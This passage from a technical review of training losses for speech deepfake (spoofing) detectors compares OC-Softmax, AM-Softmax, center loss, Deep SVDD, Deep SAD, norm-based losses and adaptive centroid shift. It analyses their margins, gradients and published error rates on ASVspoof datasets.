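Between cosines of 0.2 and 0.9, both classes violate their margins. Training raises the cosines of bona fide recordings and lowers those of spoofed ones, each with nearly the full slope of 20. If the network gives a bona fide and a spoofed recording the same embedding, with a cosine $s$ in this range, their losses add up to about $20(0.9-s)+20(s-0.2)=14$ whatever the value of $s$, so the network can reduce the total only by separating them.

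Suppose the network cannot distinguish between the recordings in some group, of which a share $p$ is bona fide. The best cosine for the group minimises

$$p\log\left(1+e^{\alpha(m_0-s)}\right)+(1-p)\log\left(1+e^{\alpha(s-m_1)}\right)$$

The loss is lowest at a cosine of about 0.23 for $p=0.4$ and about 0.87 for $p=0.6$, so a modest change in the evidence moves the score across almost the entire band. When $p$ is above 0.89, the best cosine is always 1, so the loss no longer ranks such groups.

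The band therefore separates the two classes widely in a plot of scores, but this alone does not lower the EER, which depends only on the order of the scores. Softmax and AM-Softmax also push scores higher for groups with a larger bona fide share, so all three losses should produce much the same ranking on recordings like those in training if the network is flexible enough. Any large advantage in EER has to come from where the network places unfamiliar recordings.

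### Changing the margins and the scale factor

Raising $m_0$ narrows the bona fide region. The limit is 60 degrees at 0.5 and 26 degrees at 0.9, and at 1 only an embedding that coincides with the centre reaches the margin. A narrow region leaves less room for unseen attacks, but also for genuine speech that differs from the training recordings. *SAMO* also suggests that forcing diverse speakers into one cluster may cause that cluster to include unseen attacks that would otherwise fall between denser regions of bona fide speech.

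Lowering $m_1$ pushes spoofed speech farther from the centre. As $m_1$ approaches −1, the permitted region shrinks to a point opposite the centre, and the loss gathers the known attacks there, as a two-class loss would. Raising $m_1$ lets spoofed speech come closer to the centre. The default in *Empirical Channel CM* is 0.5 rather than 0.2, which allows spoofed speech as close as 60 degrees from the centre.

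The scale factor $\alpha$ determines how sharply the loss falls off at a margin. For large $\alpha$, the loss divided by $\alpha$ approaches the hinge loss of a support vector machine, which is $\max(0,m_0-s)$ for bona fide speech. For small $\alpha$, the transition is gradual. With $\alpha=5$, the loss for a spoofed recording at 90 degrees still has a slope of 1.3 out of a maximum of 5, compared with 0.36 out of 20 in the published setting. Training would then keep pushing known attacks towards the opposite pole, so leaving them spread out depends on a fairly large $\alpha$ as well as on the margins.

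Arora, Arora and Rathore (2021) compared several margins in *Impact of Channel Variation on One-Class Learning for Speech Spoof Detection*. They passed the 2019 LA recordings through simulated codecs, the compression schemes used in telephone and internet calls, and trained the ResNet of Zhang and colleagues on one-second excerpts. They tested it on the 2019 evaluation set with similar degradation and on the real telephone speech of 2021 LA. The last column gives the distance in cosine between the margins, which for AM-Softmax is calculated assuming opposite weight vectors.

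| Loss | Degraded 2019 LA (EER) | 2021 LA (EER) | Width of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.88% | 26.67% | no margin |
| AM-Softmax, $m=0.9$ | 27.55% | 28.68% | 0.9 |
| AM-Softmax, $m=0.3$ | 21.90% | 23.40% | 0.3 |
| OC-Softmax, $m_0=0.9$, $m_1=0.3$ | 21.70% | 23.86% | 0.6 |
| OC-Softmax, $m_0=0.5$, $m_1=0.2$ | 19.88% | 22.75% | 0.3 |

Arora and colleagues conclude that confining genuine speech too strictly hurts performance on degraded recordings. Widening the permitted angle from 26 to 60 degrees in OC-Softmax lowered both error rates, which supports this. But AM-Softmax with a margin of 0.9 allows genuine speech 63 degrees and did worst of all. The size of the gap a loss requires between the classes fits the results of the margin losses better than the angle it allows genuine speech. A large required gap may be unsuitable when compression has removed much of what distinguishes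 the classes.

These error rates are very high, and five settings are too few to determine which explanation is right. But the results show that the choice of margin can matter more than the choice of loss. On 2021 LA, AM-Softmax with a margin of 0.3 slightly outperformed OC-Softmax with the tight bona fide margin.

### The 2021 experiment

Zhang and colleagues compared softmax, AM-Softmax and OC-Softmax on 2019 LA with the same features and network, and without data augmentation. The features were linear frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs), with 750 frames, or about 7.5 seconds, per input. They repeated shorter recordings to fill that length and took a random excerpt from longer ones. The network was ResNet-18, an 18-layer ResNet, with attentive pooling, which weights some moments in the recording more than others.

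They trained for 100 epochs in batches of 64, starting with a learning rate of 0.0003 and halving it every ten epochs. They used Adam to update the network and plain stochastic gradient descent to update the parameters of the loss, including the centre. They kept the version of the network with the lowest EER on the development set.

At test time, the score for OC-Softmax was the cosine between the embedding and the centre. For the other two losses, it was the cosine between the embedding and the bona fide weight vector minus the spoofed one. Scoring by cosine may have affected the softmax baseline, because plain softmax trains on dot products, which depend on the length of the embedding. The cosine discards that length, which can change how the recordings rank.

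| Loss | Development EER | Evaluation EER | A17 EER | A18 EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.35% | 4.69% | 23.48% | 0.20% |
| AM-Softmax | 0.43% | 3.26% | 13.45% | 4.27% |
| OC-Softmax | 0.20% | 2.19% | 9.22% | 0.90% |

The development results hardly distinguish the losses. That set has 2,548 bona fide recordings, so an EER of 0.20% corresponds to about five false rejections and 0.43% to about eleven. On the evaluation set, OC-Softmax reduced the EER by 33% relative to AM-Softmax and 53% relative to softmax. Zhang and colleagues also report the tandem detection cost, which measures the harm to a speaker-verification system that works alongside the countermeasure. It was 0.125 with softmax, 0.082 with AM-Softmax and 0.059 with OC-Softmax.

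The AM-Softmax baseline was not unusually weak for its time. The lowest published figure that Zhang and colleagues found for a single system without augmentation was 3.49%, from an earlier ResNet trained with the same kind of margin loss. OC-Softmax would have placed between second (1.86%) and third (2.64%) on the challenge leaderboard, where the top three entries all combined several models.

But the experiment does not isolate the benefit of treating the classes differently. Switching from AM-Softmax to OC-Softmax changed the number of weight vectors, the size of both permitted regions, the width of the band and, if the weight vectors were nearly opposite, the effective scale factor. Zhang and colleagues report AM-Softmax at only one margin, 0.9, which performed poorly on degraded speech in Arora and colleagues' tests. A fairer test would tune AM-Softmax's margin separately and repeat the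 training, since results vary from run to run.

*Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) reports better results from combining focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight, with a hinged centre loss than from combining cross-entropy with OC-Softmax, but the comparison changes both losses at once.

### Results by attack

The first version of *One-Class Learning Towards Generalized Voice Spoofing Detection* (Zhang, Jiang and Duan, 2020) gives only overall error rates. The published version adds results for each of the thirteen evaluation attacks, and these are more mixed. The largest gains for OC-Softmax are on A17, where the EER fell from 13.45% to 9.22%, and on A18, where it fell from 4.27% to 0.90%, but AM-Softmax has the lower EER on seven of the other eleven attacks.

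OC-Softmax can have the lower overall EER but the higher EER on most attacks because the overall EER pools all spoofed recordings under one threshold. An attack that the detector almost always catches contributes few errors under either loss, while a difficult one contributes many. At the overall EER threshold, OC-Softmax accepts 2.19% of the 63,882 spoofed recordings, or about 1,400. A17 supplies 4,914 of these recordings, and the detector must accept at least 9.22% of them, or about 450, because the overall threshold is more lenient than the one that balances errors on A17 alone. A17, one of thirteen attacks, therefore accounts for roughly a third of the false acceptances, if not more.

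This concentration makes the overall figure a poor measure of generalisation. A detector for unseen attacks should do well on most new synthesisers, and the thirteen results do not show that OC-Softmax does so more often than AM-Softmax. But they suggest that it makes fewer errors on the hardest attacks, which may matter more in practice because an attacker can choose the method that works best.

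AM-Softmax did much worse than plain softmax on attack A18. OC-Softmax made up most of the difference but still did worse than plain softmax.

Zhang and colleagues tested the differences on individual attacks for statistical significance at the 99% level and reported the improvement on A17 as significant. Because such a test compares two already trained networks, it indicates whether the difference would persist on more recordings of the same attack, but not whether it would persist if both networks were retrained.

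### What the projections of the embeddings can show

Zhang and colleagues also plotted the OC-Softmax embeddings in two dimensions, using the same projections for the development and evaluation sets. They used t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together, and principal component analysis (PCA), a linear projection onto the directions in which the data vary most.

A17 has an EER of 9.22%, the worst of any attack, although Zhang and colleagues describe one cluster of unseen attacks in the t-SNE plot, and especially A17, as successfully separated from bona fide speech. A plot of tens of thousands of points can show a clear gap between two clusters even when hundreds of recordings are on the wrong side. The width of the gap also does not measure the margin, because t-SNE does not preserve distances or angles between clusters.

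The PCA plot is better evidence for a gap. Since the projection is linear, two groups that a straight line separates in the plot are also separable in the full space. Zhang and colleagues see a compact bona fide cluster and an angular gap that persists on the evaluation set. But the plot keeps only two of the 256 dimensions, and PCA normally subtracts the average embedding first, which changes the origin for measuring angles. Angles in the plot therefore can't confirm that bona fide speech lies within 26 degrees of the centre or that spoofed speech lies beyond 78. A histogram of the cosines, with the margins marked, would test that directly.

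The plots cover only OC-Softmax, so they cannot show that this loss arranged unseen attacks differently from softmax or AM-Softmax. Showing that would require the same projections, or preferably the angles within and between attacks, for all three networks.

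## Using the length of the embedding and distance from a centre

OC-Softmax and the other angular losses depend on an embedding's direction but not on its length, the feature norm. A loss can instead use the length alone, or combine length and direction by measuring the embedding's distance from a centre. There is much less evidence from speech on these losses than on angular ones. No published countermeasure appears to rely on the norm alone, and most studies of how norms behave come from image classification or speaker recognition.

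### What ordinary losses do with length

Plain softmax cross-entropy uses dot products, $w\cdot x=\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta$, so the lengths of the class weight vector $w$ and the embedding $x$ both affect the loss. Xiao, Miao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adaptive Margin Circle Loss for Speaker Verification* that a network can lower this loss by lengthening the true class's weight vector, lengthening the embedding, or reducing the angle between them. They consider both lengths generally useless for recognising new speakers, which is why angular losses divide them out.

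With two classes, the loss depends on the difference between the weight vectors, $d=w_{\text{true}}-w_{\text{other}}$. If $\psi$ is the angle between $d$ and the embedding, and $p$ is the probability of the true class, then

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\psi}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \lVert x\rVert}=-(1-p)\,\lVert d\rVert\cos\psi$$

Lengthening an embedding lowers the loss if the recording is correctly classified, because $\cos\psi$ is positive, and raises it if the recording is misclassified, because $\cos\psi$ is negative. Training with softmax therefore tends to produce long embeddings for easy recordings and short ones for misclassified recordings.

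A normalised loss, by contrast, only turns the embedding. For OC-Softmax, the size of the gradient is $\alpha\,\sigma(\cdot)\sin\theta/\lVert x\rVert$, which is inversely proportional to the embedding's length. As an example, two bona fide embeddings, one of length 1 and one of length 10, both point 60 degrees away from the bona fide weight vector. The softmax weight vectors are assumed to have length 1 and point in opposite directions, and OC-Softmax uses its published settings.

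| | Length 1 | Length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, loss | 0.31 | 0.00005 |
| Softmax, size of gradient | 0.54 | 0.00009 |
| OC-Softmax, loss | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| OC-Softmax, size of gradient | 17.3 | 1.7 |

Under softmax, the longer embedding has almost no loss left to reduce, even though its direction is no better than the shorter one's. Under OC-Softmax, both embeddings have the same loss, but the longer one has a gradient ten times smaller and, being ten times as long, turns less for a step of the same size. If training moved the embeddings directly, in steps of 0.01 times the gradient, the first step would turn the short one by about 10 degrees and the long one by about 0.1 degrees. Real training changes the network's weights instead, so these figures only indicate the proportions.

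Because a normalised loss sets no target for the embedding's length, or norm, the norm can reflect different things in different networks. Kuzmin, Fedorov and Sholokhov (2022), in *Magnitude-aware Probabilistic Speaker Embeddings*, measured norms in three public speaker-recognition networks on clean speech, noisy speech and recordings without speech. All three networks had been trained with softmax-based losses, but in only one did the norms even weakly indicate speech quality.

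### Distance from a centre

The squared distance between an embedding and a centre $c$ combines length and angle:

$$\lVert x-c\rVert^2=\big(\lVert x\rVert-\lVert c\rVert\big)^2+2\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

If the embedding and the centre both have length 1, the distance between them depends only on the cosine of their angle, so a distance loss on normalised vectors is an angular loss. If the centre is the origin, the distance is the embedding's norm.

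*Center loss*, which comes from face recognition, adds this distance to cross-entropy:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_i\lVert x_i-c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

Here $c_{y_i}$ is the centre of the class of recording $i$, which follows the class's average embedding during training, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the distance term. The original loss gathers every class around its own centre. *BreathNet* (2026) applies the earlier asymmetry argument to distances instead of angles. It gathers only bona fide speech around a centre, on the grounds that deepfakes come from synthesis methods too diverse to have a reliable one, and adds a separate term that pushes deepfakes away from the bona fide centre.

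The *one-class confusion loss* dispenses with an explicit centre. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *The DKU-OPPO System for the 2022 Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification Challenge*, add up the squared distances between all pairs of bona fide embeddings in a batch and combine the sum with cross-entropy. For $n$ bona fide embeddings $e_i$ with average $\bar e$,

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2=2n\sum_i\lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2$$

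so the loss is equivalent to a center loss on bona fide speech whose centre is the batch average.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a version of AASIST trained on the 2019 LA training and development sets. They wanted to add bona fide speech from VoxCeleb2, which has over 1.1 million recordings of celebrities, but their existing countermeasure classified most of the recordings as spoofed. They kept only the roughly 20,000 it classified as bona fide.

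| Training data | Loss | EER on 2019 LA evaluation speech |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 LA | Cross-entropy | 0.570% |
| 2019 LA and VoxCeleb2 subset | Cross-entropy | 1.564% |
| 2019 LA and VoxCeleb2 subset | Cross-entropy and one-class confusion loss | 0.360% |

Adding more genuine speech made the detector worse, but the new loss then improved it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the loss brings bona fide embeddings from the two corpora closer together. This is plausible because cross-entropy alone lets a network learn to treat sounding like VoxCeleb2 as a separate sign of genuine speech, which doesn't help on the evaluation set. They did not try the loss on 2019 LA alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether it helps when all the bona fide speech comes from one source.

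When a linear classifier follows the embedding, the network can reduce center loss or the one-class confusion loss by shrinking the embeddings. Dividing every embedding by 10 and multiplying the classifier's weights by 10 leaves cross-entropy unchanged and reduces the distance term by a factor of 100, but the bona fide class is no more compact relative to its distance from spoofed speech. A penalty on large weights limits this, but a low distance loss alone does not prove that the classes have moved apart.

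### Deep SVDD and the trivial solution

The one-class SVMs of the early countermeasures fitted a boundary to existing features. *Deep SVDD* (deep support vector data description) trains the network and a surrounding sphere together. With $n$ bona fide recordings, radius $R$ and a setting $\nu$ between 0 and 1, it minimises

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i\max\left(0,\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2-R^2\right)$$

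The first term shrinks the sphere, and the second penalises recordings outside it. For given embeddings, the two terms balance when a share $\nu$ of the recordings lies outside. With $\nu=0.05$ and the 2,580 bona fide training utterances of 2019 LA, about 129 utterances would lie outside. A simpler version drops the radius and minimises the average squared distance to the centre.

Perera, Oza and Patel (2021), in *One-Class Classification*, a survey concerning images, list Deep SVDD among the methods that train only on examples of the target class. They identify compactness, meaning that examples of the same class have similar features, and descriptiveness, meaning that different classes have different features, as the properties needed for this task. Deep SVDD's loss rewards only compactness, so the network can minimise it by setting the weights of its last layer to zero and the layer's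 bias to $c$. Every recording then maps to the centre and the radius is zero. OC-Softmax would collapse in the same way without spoofed examples.

The usual precautions are to fix the centre in advance, away from the origin, and to remove all bias terms. A network with only bias-free linear layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, cannot give a constant non-zero output, because doubling its input doubles its output. This scaling is awkward for speech, because if the network takes the raw waveform as input, halving a recording's volume halves the length of its embedding and so changes its distance from the centre.

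Labelled spoofed speech is a more direct remedy. *Deep SAD* (deep semi-supervised anomaly detection) extends Deep SVDD with labelled anomalies, which it penalises by the inverse of their squared distance. When every recording has a label, the loss is

$$L=\frac1N\left(\sum_{\text{bona fide}}\lVert x_i-c\rVert^2+\eta\sum_{\text{spoofed}}\frac{1}{\lVert x_j-c\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of recordings and $\eta$ weights the anomalies. A spoofed recording at the centre has an infinite loss, so sending everything there is now the worst solution instead of the best. The slope of the spoofed term falls from 2 at distance 1 to 0.002 at distance 10. Like OC-Softmax, the loss therefore leaves known attacks alone once they are far away and does not pull them together.

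If the network cannot tell the classes apart and places all 25,380 training recordings of 2019 LA at the same distance from the centre, the lowest average loss with $\eta=1$ is 0.60, at a distance of 1.72. If it places bona fide speech at 0.5 and spoofed speech at 5, the average loss is 0.06. With labelled spoofs, separating the classes therefore lowers the loss, but a network that finds no difference between them will still place every recording at much the same distance.

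### Losses on the norm

The simplest loss on the norm alone is a two-sided hinge. It keeps bona fide norms below $r$ and spoofed norms above $r+m$:

$$L_{\text{bona fide}}=\max(0,\lVert x\rVert-r),\qquad L_{\text{spoofed}}=\max(0,r+m-\lVert x\rVert)$$

Bona fide embeddings then occupy a ball around the origin, and spoofed ones can be anywhere outside a larger ball. The gradient of the hinge points along the embedding, whereas the gradient of a normalised loss is perpendicular to it. If a bona fide and a spoofed recording have the same norm, anywhere between the two limits, their losses add up to $m$, so only separating their norms reduces the total. OC-Softmax behaves the same way between its two margins.

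With nine spoofed recordings for every bona fide one, a network that cannot separate the classes would have the lowest loss if it raised every norm to $r+m$. Giving each bona fide recording nine times the weight of a spoofed one removes that bias.

The closest published loss for speech is the *length loss* in *CLAD* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is added to other training losses. It sets $r$ to 0, so it penalises any bona fide norm above zero, and it penalises spoofed norms below 4. The bona fide term has a weight of 9. CLAD first trains its network with a contrastive loss, which gives altered copies of the same recording similar directions and different recordings different directions. Because that loss depends only on cosines, Wu and colleagues use the length to encode the label, and they argue that the two losses don't interfere with each other.

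That is true of the gradients at a given embedding but not of training as a whole. The gradient of a cosine-based loss grows as the embedding gets shorter, so pulling bona fide embeddings towards the origin makes each contrastive step rotate them by a larger angle.

The *Objectosphere loss* does the reverse. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, designed it for image classifiers that must recognise a set of known classes and reject everything else. Training includes some examples of things to reject, which they call known unknowns. The loss is

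$$J=J_E+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert x\rVert,0)^2 & \text{for known classes}\\ \lVert x\rVert^2 & \text{for known unknowns}\end{cases}$$

so known classes get norms of at least $\xi$, while the norms of known unknowns shrink towards zero. The term $J_E$ is ordinary cross-entropy for known classes. For known unknowns, it is lowest when the network gives every known class the same probability. If the last layer has no bias terms, an embedding of zero achieves this, because all the outputs are then zero. Dhamija and colleagues prove that, for known unknowns, zero is the only minimum of the complete loss.

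A countermeasure with bona fide speech as its only known class could not use $J_E$, because the softmax probability of a single class is always 1. Only the norm terms would remain, which make bona fide embeddings long and spoofed embeddings short. The table applies three of these losses to an embedding 60 degrees from a centre of length 1. The settings are $\eta=1$ for Deep SAD, $r=1$ and $m=3$ for the hinge, and $\xi=5$ for Objectosphere.

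| Loss | Bona fide, length 1 | Bona fide, length 10 | Spoofed, length 1 | Spoofed, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 1 | 91 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Two-sided hinge | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Objectosphere, norm terms | 16 | 0 | 1 | 100 |

### Which class should have short embeddings

The asymmetry argument supports short bona fide embeddings, because they occupy a compact ball around the origin and leave the space outside for attacks of every kind. Objectosphere instead compresses the known attacks into a single point and lets bona fide speech spread in all directions.

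But the origin differs from other points because a network tends to produce a short embedding when little in the input activates its features. If bona fide speech is assigned short embeddings, the network can succeed in training by responding only to traces of synthesis, and an unseen attack with none of those traces would then pass as genuine. If bona fide speech is assigned long embeddings, the network has to respond to something in human speech, and it rejects recordings that lack it. This would catch more unfamiliar attacks but would also reject genuine speech in which noise or a poor telephone line hides the expected features.

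The argument depends on unfamiliar inputs having small norms. Dhamija and colleagues found that they did in a small network trained with softmax to recognise handwritten digits. The average norm was 94.9 for digits and 32.3 for Devanagari characters, which the network had never seen. Objectosphere training, with Latin letters as known unknowns, widened the gap, with average norms of 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for Devanagari characters. Training with $J_E$ alone gave 50.1 and 1.5, so the entropy term was enough to shrink the norms of unfamiliar characters, but it also shrank those of the digits. Adding the norm terms kept the digits' norms larger.

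Both kinds of training helped the network reject unfamiliar characters. With a threshold that accepted one in a thousand Devanagari characters, the Objectosphere network still classified 91% of the digits correctly, compared with 87% for $J_E$ alone, 44% for a network with an extra class for unknowns, and none for plain softmax. However, the benefit depended on the known unknowns used in training. Training with letters helped the network reject unrelated photographs, but the reverse did not hold. Similarly, a countermeasure trained on crude attacks may not learn to reject attacks that closely resemble human speech.

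*Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), also on images, attributes the small norms to training, which forces the network to produce large norms for the images it learns from. It adds that unrecognisable or adversarial images can still activate the network's filters. This matters for anti-spoofing because some ASVspoof 5 attacks are adversarial.

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) dispute the general rule that unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms. They attribute earlier findings of small norms mostly to simple networks and very long training, and report that the pattern does not hold across modern image models. Where it does hold, it can harm detectors that score an image by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which accounts for how much the features vary in each direction. In one large model, many unfamiliar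 images had small norms, and the detector systematically accepted them as familiar. Artificially lengthening the features of unfamiliar images improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

Dividing every feature vector by its length before computing the distance improved detection in 41 of 44 models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the average share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. In the model with many small norms, this share fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on a test set that contained no familiar classes. That model had also failed 10 of 17 tests on synthetic images, such as plain black ones, but passed all 17 after normalisation.

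This is the most relevant result for a loss that gives bona fide speech small norms, since it shows a distance-based detector accepting unfamiliar inputs because their features are weak. But none of the 44 models was trained to use the norm as a score, and such training might change how a model embeds unfamiliar inputs. Placing the centre $c$ away from the origin offers some protection, because a zero embedding is then at distance $\lVert c\rVert$ from the centre and falls outside any sphere around it with a smaller radius.

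Norms can also be misleadingly large. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) notes that a detector may reject a perfect image of a cat because its feature norm is unusually high. Normalising the features substantially improved detection of images very different from the training data.

The closest image task to anti-spoofing is the detection of manipulated faces. Yermakov, Cech and Matas (2025), in *Unlocking the Hidden Potential of CLIP in Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, adapted a large pre-trained image model to one dataset of manipulated videos and tested it on five others. Normalising the features before the classifier, which discards their length, raised the area under the ROC curve (where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) by 0.5 to 5.2 points across the five test sets. No other form of regularisation they tried helped as much. Discarding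 the length therefore helped with unfamiliar manipulations, though the comparison does not include a loss designed to make the length informative.

Researchers who train with Objectosphere may still avoid the norm when scoring. In *Open-Set Face Recognition with Maximal Entropy and Objectosphere Loss*, Vareto, Linghu and colleagues (2023) trained a face-recognition network with the loss but compared faces by cosine. They had tried scores that included the norm and found problems they did not resolve.

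### Norm as a sign of recording quality

In speaker recognition, researchers have used the norm to measure how far to trust an embedding. Kuzmin and colleagues trained a network with MagFace, a loss from face recognition that extends AAM-Softmax. Its margin, which the loss adds to the angle, increases with the norm $a$ of the embedding:

$$m(a)=0.1+0.009\,(a-10)\quad\text{for } 10\le a\le 110$$

An embedding of length 10 has a margin of 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, and one of length 110 has a margin of 1 radian, or 57 degrees. A second term in the loss is lower for longer embeddings. The embedding of a clear recording can be long and still satisfy the larger margin. If a recording is too noisy for its embedding to get close to its speaker's weight vector, the loss is lower when the embedding stays short.

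Kuzmin and colleagues added white noise to test recordings and found that the norm rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. Recordings without speech had smaller norms than clean speech, and the separation was clearer than in the three public networks. On a set of distant and noisy recordings, discarding the 20% of comparisons with the smallest norms halved the EER for speaker verification. But shorter clips also had larger norms, even though they contain less information about the speaker, so Kuzmin and colleagues corrected for duration when they used the norm in scoring.

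These results come from networks trained to identify speakers, and a countermeasure may learn different features. But if noise shortens a countermeasure's embeddings, a detector that gives bona fide speech short embeddings may accept noisy spoofed speech, and one that gives it long embeddings may reject noisy bona fide speech. A cosine score does not depend on length, although noise can also change an embedding's direction.

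### A test on spoofed speech

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of a norm loss in anti-spoofing. They trained four versions of AASIST on 2019 LA and evaluated them on its evaluation set, where most attacks are new. Training for all four included audio altered with noise, volume changes, fades, echoes and other effects. For each version, they set the threshold at the EER on unaltered recordings, then altered only the spoofed recordings and counted how many the detector accepted.

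| Training | Unaltered | Noise, 25 dB | Noise, 20 dB | Noise, 15 dB | Half volume | Strongest fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 3.02% | 1.67% | 0.71% | 0.12% | 4.80% | 11.47% |
| Cross-entropy and length loss | 2.00% | 2.72% | 4.17% | 6.63% | 13.87% | 4.43% |
| Contrastive | 4.36% | 4.61% | 4.20% | 2.52% | 1.09% | 1.95% |
| Contrastive and length loss | 1.11% | 0.78% | 0.52% | 0.12% | 0.70% | 0.81% |

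The noise columns give signal-to-noise ratios, so 15 dB is the noisiest. The two contrastive versions also had a final cross-entropy training stage.

On unaltered recordings, the length loss reduced errors in both comparisons. Pulling bona fide speech towards the origin therefore did not make the system accept more unseen attacks overall, although Wu and colleagues give no results for individual attacks. The baselines were also weak. The published AASIST, without a length loss or altered training data, had an error rate of 0.83% in its best run and 1.13% on average, about the same as the best version here.

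Results on altered recordings were more mixed. When added to cross-entropy, the length loss increased false acceptances in 23 of the 33 alterations tested. With cross-entropy alone, spoofed speech became easier to reject as white noise increased, but with the length loss it became steadily harder. This would happen if noise masked the traces of synthesis and the network classified speech without those traces as genuine. The results for volume fit this pattern less well, because reducing it to a tenth caused fewer false acceptances (2.24%) than halving it. With contrastive training, the length loss instead reduced false acceptances in 32 of the 33 alterations. That training teaches the network to give a recording and its noisy copy similar embeddings, so it may have kept noise from hiding the traces.

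The test provides limited evidence about norms because Wu and colleagues did not alter the bona fide recordings. A detector could therefore score well by rejecting anything that sounded processed, and the results do not show how often it would reject a genuine speaker in a noisy room.

The detectors also made their final decision with a linear classifier, not by the norm. A linear classifier can only divide the space with a flat boundary, so it could not separate bona fide embeddings near the origin from spoofed embeddings that surrounded them on all sides. The low error rates mean that most spoofed embeddings must have been on one side, so much of the separation still came from direction. The experiment supports adding the length loss to contrastive training, but it does not show how well a detector would do if it accepted or rejected recordings by their norm.

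## Choosing the centre, and using more than one

OC-Softmax scores every recording by its angle to a single reference vector, the centre, so a badly placed centre affects every score. The network learns the centre by backpropagation along with its other weights. Researchers have since questioned whether the centre should be learned this way and whether one centre is enough.

### How spoofed speech moves a learned centre

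Under backpropagation the centre follows the gradient of the loss, and every recording in the batch contributes to that gradient, whatever its class. For OC-Softmax, with $s$ again the cosine between the embedding and the centre, the contributions are

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{bona fide}}}{\partial w}=-\alpha\,\sigma\big(\alpha(m_0-s)\big)\,\frac{\hat x-s\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{spoofed}}}{\partial w}=\alpha\,\sigma\big(\alpha(s-m_1)\big)\,\frac{\hat x-s\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

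A training step therefore turns the centre towards bona fide embeddings and away from spoofed ones. Spoofed embeddings have less effect the further they are past their margin. With the published settings and nine spoofed recordings for every bona fide one, nine spoofed embeddings at 90 degrees from the centre, all on the same side of it, push it about twice as hard as one bona fide embedding at 18 degrees pulls it. At 100 degrees, their combined push is about thirty times weaker than at 90. Known attacks therefore influence the centre mainly early in training, and later only if their embeddings stay close to the margin.

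Kim, Jang and Kim (2024) object in *One-Class Learning with Adaptive Centroid Shift for Audio Deepfake Detection* that spoofed examples can make the centre less representative of the bona fide class. The objection follows from the asymmetry argument. If the six training attacks are a poor guide to future ones, their positions should not help decide where genuine speech should lie.

### Adaptive Centroid Shift

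Kim and colleagues calculate the centre from bona fide embeddings alone. The first bona fide embedding serves as the initial centre. If $C_i$ is the centre after batch $i$, computed from $n$ bona fide recordings so far, and the next batch contains $s$ bona fide recordings with average embedding $E_{i+1}$, the new centre is

$$C_{i+1}=\frac{nC_i+sE_{i+1}}{n+s}$$

Here $s$ is a count, not a cosine. The centre is the plain average of every bona fide embedding the network has produced since training began. Spoofed recordings can affect it indirectly by changing the network that produces the embeddings.

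Kim and colleagues use one bona fide recording for every nine spoofed ones, so each batch of 20 has two bona fide and eighteen spoofed recordings. This is close to the ratio in the 2019 LA training set as a whole. They warn that too many bona fide recordings in a batch can shift the centre and make training less stable.

The centre moves less as $n$ grows. If two new embeddings averaged to a vector as long as the centre and perpendicular to it, they would turn the centre by 45 degrees in the second batch, but by only 0.04 degrees after one pass through the 2,580 bona fide training utterances and 0.004 degrees after ten. By then, half of the centre's weight comes from embeddings the network produced in its first five passes, so the centre lags behind the network. The formula also averages embeddings without dividing them by their lengths, so long embeddings have more influence on the centre's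 direction even though the loss ignores length.

After each update of the centre, the network trains on a loss with no margin and no scale factor:

$$L=-\frac{1}{M_b}\sum_{\text{bona fide}}\cos(x_i,C)+\frac{1}{M_s}\sum_{\text{spoofed}}\cos(x_j,C)$$

$M_b$ and $M_s$ are the numbers of bona fide and spoofed recordings in the batch. The loss averages each class separately, so if the batch has nine spoofed recordings for every bona fide one, each bona fide recording counts as much as nine spoofed ones. If the network collapses and gives every recording the same embedding, the two terms cancel and the loss is 0, which is worse than the −2 for perfect separation.

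Kim and colleagues fine-tuned XLS-R on 2019 LA, pooled its output into a weighted mean and standard deviation over time, and evaluated the model on the 2021 sets. They compared their loss with weighted cross-entropy and OC-Softmax, and tested four ways of setting the centre.

| Loss | How the centre is set | 2021 DF (EER) | 2021 LA (EER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | no centre | 3.14% | 1.67% |
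| OC-Softmax | backpropagation | 2.48% | 1.55% |
| Cosine loss | random, never updated | 3.13% | not reported |
| Cosine loss | backpropagation | 2.52% | not reported |
| Cosine loss | running average for five epochs, then fixed | 2.44% | not reported |
| Cosine loss | running average throughout | 2.19% | 1.30% |

OC-Softmax and the full method differ in both the centre and the loss, but the rows with the cosine loss help to separate the two effects. With that loss, switching from backpropagation to the running average lowered the EER by 0.33 percentage points. OC-Softmax and the cosine loss differ by only 0.04 points when both learn their centre by backpropagation. Nearly all of the improvement over OC-Softmax therefore seems to come from the change of centre.

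A centre fixed after five epochs did slightly better than one learned by backpropagation, with an EER of 2.44% against 2.52%. The error on the development set stopped falling as soon as the centre was fixed, which is a little surprising because the running average moves very slowly by the sixth epoch. Kim and colleagues give one result per configuration, so some of these small differences may come from the random seed.

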